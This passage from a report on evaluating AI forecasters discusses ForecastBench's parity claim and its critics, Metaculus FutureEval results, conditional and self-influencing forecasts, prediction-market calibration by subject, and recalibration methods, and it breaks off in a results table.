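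2. Entrants to the main "tournament" board get the questions along with those prices, and may use any tools they like. A separate "baseline" board is for plain models without prices or tools.
3. As questions resolve, the benchmark scores the forecasts and adjusts the scores for difficulty.
4. After 50 days, a new system joins the main leaderboard, where the market and dataset halves count equally.

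The adjustment is necessary because the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and today's AI systems are answering different ones. For a market question, the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score, calculated from the price on the day of the deadline, from the forecaster's. A negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. If the market price was 70% and the event happened, the market's Brier score is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04, which adjusts to −0.05, and one who said 60% scores 0.16, which adjusts to 0.07.

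Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from all the entrants' scores. If one model averages 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.20 on a later set, the later set looks 0.05 harder, and a new system that scores 0.17 on it counts as having scored 0.12 on the 2024 questions. The comparison with superforecasters therefore depends on other models' scores. Bastani and colleagues warn that the rankings become less certain as entrants have fewer questions in common. GPT-4.5, which led the AI systems in their 2025 results, shared no questions with the superforecasters.

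The leaderboard shows the adjusted result on a scale called the Brier Index:

$$\text{Brier Index}=100\times\left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right).$$

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because squared probabilities are hard to picture and most people expect a higher score to be better. Someone who gave 70.6% to everything that happened and 29.4% to everything that didn't would score 70.6. The index is not a hit rate, since a forecaster who always puts 51% on the right side has a hit rate of 100% and an index of 51.

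Kučinskas and colleagues first wrongly called the index strictly proper. On a single question it depends only on the absolute error, so it rewards exaggerated forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, acknowledged the error after a reader pointed it out. The ranking is unaffected because the benchmark averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index, and the conversion keeps them in the same order.

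### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning.

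The Institute tested each system against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too high to reject equal accuracy, but they don't establish that the systems were equally accurate. On market questions alone, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which the Institute said no model had done before. Another 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

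According to the announcement, the statistical link to the 2024 human forecasts weakens with time, and the margins of error overlapped so much that the results fit a tie between AI and humans better than an AI lead. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace that link with a direct comparison. As of early December, its results do not appear to be out.

### Good Judgment's objections

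Later that month, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it could lose customers if people believe that AI forecasts are just as good. But its objections can be checked against the benchmark's design.

Its first objection is to the human forecasts. The superforecasters took part once, worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. An earlier post, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, adds that they had a great many questions and little time, and that each question got about eight forecasters. A basic order from Good Judgment gets at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news comes in. This is a good argument against the claim that AI matches the best that human forecasters can do, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that AI matches the median of superforecasters who work fast and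 alone.

Good Judgment says the mix of questions also favours AI. Looking up long data series helps with dataset questions, and developers now know the templates and can train for them. Some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Few resemble the new, thinly documented situations that Good Judgment's clients ask about. The Institute itself says that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions.

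A system may also copy the market prices it is given. In the 2025 results, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Bastani and colleagues had reported this themselves, noting that it "reveals little about underlying capabilities". Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't say whether the newer systems do the same.

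Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports another problem raised by superforecasters the Institute surveyed. Several AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Something like this happened on the preliminary board. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved.

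Good Judgment's own evidence is weaker than its criticism. It cites a *Financial Times* backtest on Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI forecaster only matched the market and relied on market-based trackers to do so. In November, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races. One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would have the better score whichever way it went. However, about four-fifths of the gap comes from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, where the superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket in Democrats who won. A single lean towards the Democrats would have improved their score in all four states, so the 16 races amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests.

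### Comparing forecasters with the market price

Both sides in this dispute treated market questions as the harder test. An independent analysis by a pseudonymous writer, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, asked what a score on them means. Because the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score, a forecaster who submits the market price has an adjusted score of about zero. Dominus worked out where that point falls on the Brier Index. These are the figures for market questions in August 2026:

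| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price in the instructions | 70.9 |
| Anyone who submits the price on the day of the deadline | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Knowing the price raised the benchmark's own models by about 16 points, yet they would have done better still by repeating it unchanged.

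Dominus then tested each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions by recalculating its average score on 2,000 random resamples of its questions. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi and the superforecasters were significantly better. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the superforecasters' was −0.0173 (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016). Chance could explain both results, because about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and about two of them would look significantly better by chance even if none had a real advantage.

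This test and the Institute's answer different questions. The Institute asked whether AI systems are as accurate as superforecasters, and Dominus asked whether either is more accurate than the market. If an AI and a panel of superforecasters both submitted the market price, they would tie exactly and neither would have added anything. Parity is therefore compatible with both sides contributing little beyond a number that anyone can look up. (The superforecasters had the price too, and one wrote that 36% seemed "about right".)

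Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price in their instructions, but the test scored them against the price at the deadline, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate. Against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard (75%) scored no better than an entry that copied that price. The test was also poorly suited to finding a single winner. One outstanding entry among 527 would have needed a p-value below 0.0001 to survive the correction for multiple comparisons, but the smallest possible p-value with 2,000 resamples was 0.0005.

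Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for Cassi and the superforecasters deserve weight because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's point of comparison from the start, although their score rests on only 57 resolved market questions. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Institute singled it out for ranking high on largely the same data.

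*Beyond Brier* points out that when every forecaster answers the same questions, subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's score shifts them all equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. But how a forecaster scores relative to the market matters to a user who can see the market price for free.

The level of the index also changes over time. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though they made no new forecasts. This happened because the benchmark adds the average difficulty of all its market questions back into every score before converting it to an index, and the newer questions were harder. Indexes from different months should therefore not be compared.

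### FutureEval: professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records, answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. The professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots can't see them. Metaculus chooses the ten bots for the AI team by their results on separate questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions.

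The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. If the professionals give an event a probability of 80%, the bots give it 79% and it happens, the bots score −1.26. The table combines results from *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

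| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The last interval is calculated from the published two-sided p-value of 0.935. It is wider than the one for spring, so the smaller gap in summer is not stronger evidence that the teams are equal. The improvement since 2025 is much clearer. The bots would score −20 for saying 65.5% where the professionals said 80%. Good Judgment said in July that professionals were beating AI "by a large margin" in these tournaments, which was true of the results available then, but Metaculus published the spring result in September.

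Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. A bot team's score also depends on which bots are included. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1 against the professionals.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, in which anyone can compete against bots, are similar but noisier, since it has only about fifty questions a season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.) These rankings depend on who is counted as a competitor. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus' own simple bots came 33rd. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that this was in the top 3% of all 1,130 human entrants, but only in the top 61% of the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

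Two benchmarks with different weaknesses both show that the best AI systems now forecast short-term public questions about as well as very good human forecasters. But nearly all the benchmark questions are about events that somebody already tracks, in wording that has already been checked.

### Conditional and causal questions

People often want a forecast to help them choose between actions, so they ask what will happen *if* something is done. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems had probably improved but remained below top superforecasters. The Institute is preparing a new test. Several companies already offer conditional forecasts as a product.

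The original ForecastBench came close to testing this. It paired questions and asked AI systems for the probability of each combination of answers, which can be used to calculate conditional probabilities. But to save money, Karger and colleagues left these pairs out of the questions they gave people, so the AI systems' answers can't be compared with human ones.

Checking conditional forecasts takes many questions because nobody can score a forecast unless its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, 500 questions yield about 100 scores. The user also usually cares about the difference between two forecasts, at most one of which can be scored. Suppose a system puts the chance of a recession at 12% if a bill passes and 10% if it fails. An error of three points in either number would hardly show in a calibration test, but it could reverse the system's advice about the bill.

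Forecasts can be checked for consistency without knowing the outcomes. The overall probability of an event must lie between its probability if a given condition holds and its probability if it doesn't. A system's forecasts are therefore inconsistent if it gives a 30% chance of a recession overall, but 40% if a bill passes and 35% if it fails. Failing this check shows that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though forecasts that pass can still be inaccurate.

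Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the user's question. Alexander's example is whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. A bad economy under a Republican president makes a Democratic victory more likely, and may then persist whoever wins. In an illustration with invented numbers, the economy has an even chance of being bad before the election. Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% if it is good. Whoever wins, the economy is bad the next year 70% of the time if it was bad before and 20% if it was good. The correct conditional forecasts for a bad economy next year are then 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose. A reader could easily conclude from the 20-point gap that a Democratic victory harms the economy, although it has no effect in this illustration.

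Forecasting separately for a good and a bad starting economy removes the gap in this example. An AI can do the same for many background conditions at once, which would be too tedious for people, but this helps only if the list includes the conditions that matter. Researchers can't rerun an election to check a forecast, so the Institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a free strategy game in the style of *Civilization*, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This should show whether a system can tell causal questions from conditional ones, but not how well it forecasts the effects of real policies.

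### Vague questions and obscure events

A user might ask whether things will calm down in the Middle East, or whether their industry is in trouble. The system can't give a probability until it has defined what counts as a "yes". Suppose it takes "a recession" to mean an official declaration within the year and gives 20% without telling the user its definition, while the user would also count a year of layoffs and falling sales, which has a 45% chance. The system may be perfectly calibrated on the question it chose and still mislead the user. Benchmarks can't detect this because their organisers settle the wording beforehand. Good Judgment found in its own trials that AI systems wrote ambiguous resolution criteria and assumed that data existed when it did not. This suggests that turning users' questions into precise ones is a weak point, although Good Judgment has an interest in saying so.

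Some questions have no answer to forecast, such as when a company will release a product it has already cancelled, and the system should say so. A tester can mix such questions with ordinary ones and count how often the system spots them and how often it wrongly refuses an answerable question. Without the second count, a system could score well by refusing anything difficult.

Benchmarks also favour events that get attention. ForecastBench favours heavily traded questions, which are better worded but cover topics that many people have already researched and priced. Someone who asks whether a local hospital will close its maternity ward has no market to consult and perhaps two newspaper articles to read. The models that scored 51.5 without the market price show how much a benchmark result can depend on it. Those models had no search tools and many were old, so a current AI forecaster would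 do better, but its benchmark score may not carry over to questions like the one about the maternity ward.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Benchmark forecasts rarely affect events, because hardly anyone acts on them. A forecast that reaches the right people can.

Suppose a town has a 60% chance of a disease outbreak if nobody takes precautions. For each percentage point in the published forecast, enough people take precautions to lower the risk by half a point. If the health office publishes 60%, the risk drops to 30%, and over many such cases the office will look badly overconfident. If it publishes 40%, the risk becomes 40% and its record will look perfect. But the town needs to know the 60% risk of doing nothing when it decides on precautions, and a forecast above 40% would prevent more outbreaks.

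The opposite case is worse. Let a bank have a 5% chance of a run if the published forecast is zero, and let every point in the forecast add 0.9 points, as frightened depositors withdraw their money. With a published forecast of *x*, the chance of a run is 0.05 + 0.9*x*, and the expected Brier score works out as

$$0.05+0.8x-0.8x^2.$$

The only calibrated forecast, 50%, has the worst expected score, 0.25. Forecasts of 0% and 100% both have an expected score of 0.05, so a forecaster who keeps the bank safe scores the same as one who almost certainly destroys it. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't change the event's probability.

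When withholding forecasts does no harm, an evaluator can measure how publishing them affects events by publishing a random half, sealing the other half, and comparing how often the predicted events happen in each group. Flood warnings can't be tested this way because withholding them could cause harm. In such cases, the system should specify which probability it is giving, such as the chance of a flood if nobody strengthens the river banks, and evaluators should keep these forecasts out of its ordinary calibration record.

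### Sampling and scoring real questions

Good Judgment would like a continuing contest with questions that public and private decision-makers nominate, several formats and horizons, and an open record. That would be closer to real use than the current benchmarks. But nominated questions are the ones that somebody thought suitable for a contest. To learn how a system does for its users, an evaluator has to draw questions at random from those that users actually put to it. The procedure could run like this:

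1. Draw the sample soon after users ask, before anyone knows the outcomes, with their consent and without personal details. If a thousand people ask about the same election, treat their questions as one group.
2. Save the answer each user saw, including any words around the number. A later rerun may use a newer model or fresher news.
3. Have people who haven't seen the forecast sort the questions into those that are clear, those that need rewording, conditional ones, those whose outcome the user can influence, and those with no answer.
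4. Ask two people to write resolution criteria for each vague question independently. If their versions resolve differently, score the forecast against both and report the gap.
5. On the same day, record some simple alternatives, such as the base rate, a plain model's answer and the market price if there is one. Give a random subset to good human forecasters.
6. Score everything that resolves, and publish the share of questions that the system declined, that nobody could resolve, or that are still open.

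Evaluators need to sample rare kinds of question more heavily, then weight the scores by how often users ask each kind. Suppose users ask 8,000 finance questions and 400 health questions, and the evaluator draws 200 of each. If the Brier scores are 0.12 for finance and 0.22 for health, the plain average is 0.17, which describes the evaluator's sample. The weighted average is 0.125, which describes a typical user question. A patient should look at the health score of 0.22.

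Such a test would not need a huge sample. In the earlier example of a forecaster who says 80% or 20% and is right 70% of the time, the penalties have a standard deviation of about 0.27, so 400 independent questions would be enough to estimate the average Brier score to within about 0.03. That is too coarse to rank the leading systems, but it would show whether a system that scores 0.10 on a benchmark scores 0.10 or 0.20 on its users' questions.

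## Does calibration hold across subject areas, and can it be repaired?

Suppose a system gives 200 events a 70% chance, half of them in politics and half in finance. If 80 of the political events and 60 of the financial ones happen, the overall frequency is exactly 70%, even though the forecasts were ten points too low for politics and ten points too high for finance. Someone who should act when the chance exceeds 75% will wrongly hold back on political questions, and someone with a threshold of 65% will wrongly act on financial ones.

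The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.21, and under Murphy's decomposition none of it comes from miscalibration. But forecasts of 80% for politics and 60% for finance would have lowered the score to 0.20. When the two subjects are pooled, that 0.01 difference is counted as weak discrimination, because the system failed to separate the likelier political events from the less likely financial ones.

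The pooled frequency also depends on the mix of questions. If there were 300 political questions and 100 financial ones, 75% of the events would happen, and the same system would look too cautious.

### Market prices by subject and time to resolution

Prediction markets have enough resolved contracts to show how much calibration differs between subject areas. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in about 429,000 yes/no contracts up to the end of 2025. About 65 million of the trades were on Kalshi and the rest were on Polymarket.

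Le sorted the Kalshi trades by six subject areas, nine ranges of time to resolution and four trade sizes, which makes 216 groups. For each group, Le compared prices with outcomes to estimate a calibration slope (above 1 if prices are too close to 50%, below 1 if they are too extreme) and an intercept. The analysis left out prices below 5 cents or above 95 cents, where a one-cent change has a large effect on the log-odds, and contracts with fewer than ten trades. These are the Kalshi slopes with all trade sizes combined:

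| Time to resolution | Politics | Sports | Crypto | Finance | Weather | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 1–3 hours | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| 3–6 hours | 1.32 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 6–12 hours | 1.55 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 12–24 hours | 1.48 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
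| 1–2 days | 1.52 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 2–7 days | 1.83 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 1 week–1 month | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| Over 1 month | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 0.96 |

Political prices are too close to 50% at almost every horizon. Weather prices are too extreme in the last two days before the result and too close to 50% before that. Sports prices are close to calibrated in the last week and too close to 50% earlier. In every area except entertainment, prices more than a month ahead are too close to 50%.

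The same price therefore means different things. With an intercept of zero, a price *p* corresponds to a probability of

$$p^*=\frac{p^{\,b}}{p^{\,b}+(1-p)^{\,b}},$$

where *b* is the slope. A political contract at 70 cents a week before resolution has a slope of 1.83, which gives about 83%. A weather contract at 70 cents in its last hour has a slope of 0.69, which gives 64%. The intercepts matter too. Across the political groups they average almost zero, but a typical one is about 0.2 above or below it, enough to move the 83% to anywhere between 79% and 85%. The average intercept for weather is −0.15, which would lower the 64% to 61%.

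Le checked the pattern with a method like CORP, which does not assume a particular shape for the calibration curve. At a price of 75 cents, events happened an estimated 89% of the time in politics, 69% in weather and between 74% and 78% in the other four areas.

Politics also shows why a Brier score for each area cannot reveal where calibration fails. Political contracts had the largest expected calibration error, 0.117, compared with 0.007 to 0.022 in the other areas. But they also had the best Brier score, 0.119, compared with 0.185 for the well-calibrated sports contracts. Their prices were too cautious, but they still scored best because they clearly separated the events that happened from those that didn't.

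Pooling can also mislead within a subject area, because the pooled slope may not describe any of the groups in it. The only pooled political slope below 1 is 0.93, for trades one to three hours before resolution. Contracts about the Trump administration made up 63% of those trades and had a slope of 1.08. Electoral College contracts had a slope of 1.81, and a small group about the Biden administration had a slope of −0.14, meaning that events with higher prices happened slightly less often.

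### Which of these findings hold up

Political prices tend to be too close to 50% on both exchanges. Over the seven horizons that Le could compare, the average political slope was 1.61 on Kalshi and 1.45 on Polymarket. Le excluded the two shortest horizons because Polymarket's trade times are uncertain by about three hours. The slopes differ more at particular horizons. More than a month ahead, they were 1.73 on Kalshi but only 1.08 on Polymarket. Sports and crypto prices on Polymarket were close to calibrated on average, with slopes of 1.06.

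Le also found that prices were more underconfident in large political trades on Kalshi than in small ones, with a slope of 1.74 for trades of over 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts. The difference was smaller on Polymarket, and Le could not rule out chance after accounting for trades in the same market sharing an outcome.

Polymarket had too few weather contracts for Le to compare. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) has since covered 2,189 of its markets on daily maximum temperatures in ten cities. Temperature ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents six hours before the day's peak won about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. For cheap contracts, the error was at most about one point. This agrees with Le's finding that weather prices are too extreme shortly before resolution, although the study includes only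 one kind of weather contract.

The individual slopes are much less certain than one would expect from the number of trades, because all the trades in a contract share one outcome and contracts on the same election tend to resolve together. When Le allowed for this by resampling whole events, the standard errors were about 50 times larger than when every trade was treated as independent. Subject, horizon and trade size at first seemed to explain 87% of the variation among the 216 slopes, but the model was flexible enough to explain a third of it even after Le shuffled the slopes at random. With the larger standard errors, about half of the variation was noise and 46% (95% interval 31% to 62%) reflected real differences. Politics still stood out as too cautious, and weather and entertainment as more extreme than average. Sports, crypto and finance were not distinguishable from the average.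 A reader can therefore trust the direction of the political correction more than the exact figure of 83%.

The long-horizon results are also hard to interpret because many weather and crypto contracts exist for only a few hours or days. The few that trade more than a month ahead are unusual, so a change in slope with horizon may reflect a different mix of contracts. Le repeated the analysis on 2,859 contracts that traded in all of four broad horizon ranges. Political prices were still too cautious at every horizon, and sports prices still became more cautious at longer horizons, but the crypto and weather slopes were erratic.

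Le suggests that traders with strong opposing convictions keep political prices near the middle, and that weather traders overreact to the latest forecast. The data cannot confirm either explanation. Fees are an unlikely cause, since Le estimates them at a little over one cent per contract in both politics and sports.

### AI forecasters by subject

The evidence on AI forecasters is thinner, and much of it concerns accuracy rather than calibration. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without any search tools. These are the Brier scores of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on questions that resolved after June 2025:

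| Area | Questions | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 |
| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| Crypto | 178 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.205 | 0.208 |

Geopolitics was the older version's best area and the newer version's worst, even though the newer version's training data ran to August 2025 and could have included some of the outcomes. With only 34 questions, a few confident mistakes could account for much of the gap, but users can't assume that an upgrade keeps the older model's strengths. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

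Differences between areas in this table partly reflect how hard the questions were. In Le's Kalshi data, 24% of weather contracts and 41% of sports contracts resolved "yes". Always forecasting those rates would score 0.18 for weather and 0.24 for sports. If Polymarket's rates are similar, most of Opus 4.1's apparent advantage in weather over sports comes from the difference in base rates.

Trading results are even harder to interpret. *Prediction Arena* (2026) reports that six AI models trading on Kalshi won between 0% and 55% of their bets on financial markets and generally less than half of those on politics. A trader who buys contracts at 20 cents and wins 30% of the time makes a good profit, so a model that wins less than half its bets doesn't necessarily make bad forecasts. One model's perfect record on crypto came from only two bets.

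In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) investigated why a model might do worse in some areas. They tested what four models remembered of 1,300 Polymarket questions that resolved in 2023 and 2024, then had them forecast 1,350 open questions. The models remembered elections and economics best. Their forecasts were worse on questions that resembled past events whose outcomes they had misremembered, and the link was about three times as strong for wrong memories as for missing ones. A developer could use such a memory test to find weak areas before any new questions resolve.

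However, outcomes for the open questions were not yet known, so Bhaskara and colleagues measured error as distance from the market price. Le's results make that a doubtful standard in politics. If political events priced at 70% happen 83% of the time, a model that correctly forecasts 83% is scored as 13 points off.

### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Medical risk models can also do worse at hospitals that didn't supply their data. A well-known case is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, built by Epic, an American hospital records software company. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

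In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays. They measured discrimination by the chance that a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who did not, where guessing gives 50%. Epic had reported 76–83%, but the Michigan team found 63%, and calibration was poor. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the model missed two-thirds of all patients who developed it.

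Epic disputed the findings and said that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, which may explain some of the gap. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis, and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. By recommending this local repair, Epic in effect conceded that results from other hospitals were not enough.

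### Calibration within subgroups

A system is calibrated within subgroups if, in each group, about 70% of the events given 70% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking one way of dividing the questions at a time is not enough. Suppose a system makes 100 forecasts of 70% in each cell of this table, which gives the share of events that happened:

| | Resolves within a month | Resolves later |
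|---|---|---|
| Politics | 80% | 60% |
| Finance | 60% | 80% |

The system is off by ten percentage points in every combination of subject and horizon. It still looks perfectly calibrated in politics, in finance, at short horizons and at long ones, because the errors cancel and every row and column averages 70%.

Multicalibration, a standard that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, requires calibration within every group on a fixed list, and the groups may overlap. The list could include politics, short-horizon questions, and short-horizon political questions. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai and colleagues measure the error as

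$$\max_{G,B}\;\left|\frac1N\sum_{i\in G\cap B}(y_i-p_i)\right|,$$

where *G* is a group, *B* is a range of stated probabilities, and *N* is the total number of forecasts. In the example, the error is zero if the list contains only the rows and columns, and 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 if it includes the cells. Because the sum is divided by all the forecasts, small groups barely register. A 20-point error in a group with 1% of the forecasts counts for only 0.002, though it matters just as much to the people who rely on those forecasts.

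A procedure can remove such errors from a given record. It finds the group and probability range with the largest error, shifts the forecasts there by the average gap, and repeats until no error exceeds a chosen limit. If those forecasts are a share *w* of the total and their average gap is *g*, the shift lowers the Brier score by $wg^2$. In the example, correcting one cell lowers the score by 0.0025 and correcting all four lowers it by 0.01. The score can't fall below zero, so the procedure has to stop eventually.

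Finer groups are harder to test because they contain fewer cases. Le's table has 54 combinations of area and horizon. Detecting a ten-point gap at a stated probability of 80% takes about 137 independent forecasts, so testing every combination would take about 7,400 forecasts at that one probability. A benchmark with 500 resolved questions has about nine per combination, spread over all probabilities. Small groups also look worse calibrated than they are, so a procedure that keeps correcting the largest gap will often be correcting noise. An evaluator should therefore choose a short list of groups before seeing the results, based on what users ask about and where there is reason to expect different errors.

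### Fitting a repair

The usual repair is logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling. The maker fits a slope and an intercept to resolved forecasts, then uses them to adjust new ones. A fair test has four steps:

1. Choose a date and fit the rule only to questions that resolved before it.
2. Fix the rule.
3. Apply it to forecasts for later questions.
4. Compare the Brier scores of the adjusted and original forecasts on those questions.

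Dividing the questions by date matters because questions from the same weeks often depend on the same events. A random division would put some questions about an election in the fitting set and others in the test set, which would make the rule seem to work better than it does.

A global rule uses the same slope and intercept for every subject area. It would do nothing in the opening example, since the overall record is already calibrated. Separate rules for each area would fix that example but would be unreliable in areas with few cases. Partial pooling sets each area's correction between the area's own estimate and the overall one, and closer to its own when the area has more data.

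Suppose that a system is calibrated overall, and that the true gaps in its various areas typically differ from zero by about five points. It has given an 80% chance to 400 finance events and 20 health events, and 70% happened in each area. The observed gap is ten points in both, but the standard error is 2 points in finance and 8.9 in health. The share of the observed gap to correct is

$$\frac{5^2}{5^2+\text{standard error}^2},$$

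which is 86% in finance and 24% in health. The finance forecasts go down to about 71% and the health forecasts only to about 78%. If the next 200 health events also happen 70% of the time, the health correction will grow.

The rule also has to suit the kind of error present. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, studied an AI forecaster that searches the web and keeps a written summary of the evidence, and used partial pooling to give each source of questions its own offset, which moves all its forecasts up or down. That suits an area where forecasts are generally too high or too low. Political market prices are instead too close to 50%. A week before resolution, a price of 70 cents should be read as a probability of about 83%, and 30 cents as about 17%. An offset that corrected the 70-cent contracts would make the 30-cent ones worse. Correcting both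 requires a separate slope for politics, which takes more data to estimate reliably.

### What repairs have gained

Metaculus tried logistic recalibration on its bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both gains were statistically significant. These gains are useful because leading forecasters often differ by 0.01 or less. For the FiveThirtyNine bot, recalibration lowered the backtest score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952.

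In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) fitted recalibration rules to Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between April and July 2025, then tested them on 1,614 questions that resolved from August 2025 to January 2026. Platt scaling improved the Brier score of the language model Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.146 to 0.129 and lowered its expected calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034. It left discrimination unchanged, because a rule that only stretches or shifts the scale keeps the forecasts in the same order.

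Recalibration can only remove miscalibration that exists, so better-calibrated systems benefit less. One model in the same test, which its developers had already trained on the outcomes of forecasting questions, scored 0.137 before Platt scaling and 0.138 after it. Murphy's version with offsets for each source raised Kimi K2.5's score on the Brier Index by about one point when the model had access to market prices and by 1.8 points when it didn't. (At that level, one point equals roughly 0.005 in Brier score.) The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear overall gain.

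Correcting errors that affect only a few forecasts can also improve the average score too little to detect. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible curve to prices from temperature markets up to May 2026 and tested it on July's markets. It brought no significant improvement, because most prices were already close to calibrated. But expensive contracts were still overpriced in July. Betting against them in the last twelve hours would have returned about 51% after fees in a sample of 184 trades, with a 95% interval from 2% to 103%. This calculation ignores the gap between buying and selling prices. A correction that hardly changes the average score would still help someone who relies on the market only when its prices imply near certainty.

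Combining models is another way to improve calibration. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports that averaging pairs of weaker models with learned weights improved calibration considerably more often on finance questions than on political ones. The finance and political tests used different questions and different models, so the subject may not explain the difference.

### When a repair makes things worse

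Dai, Teehan and colleagues also applied their rules to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, which had supplied none of the data for fitting them. They had chosen the questions by similar criteria of topic and trading volume. These are the results of Platt scaling for two open models:

| Model and questions | Brier score, before → after | Expected calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, later Metaculus and Polymarket questions | 0.158 → 0.142 | 0.111 → 0.079 |
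| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi questions | 0.238 → 0.251 | 0.097 → 0.148 |
| Qwen3-8B, later Metaculus and Polymarket questions | 0.185 → 0.151 | 0.164 → 0.094 |
| Qwen3-8B, Kalshi questions | 0.258 → 0.258 | 0.116 → 0.146 |

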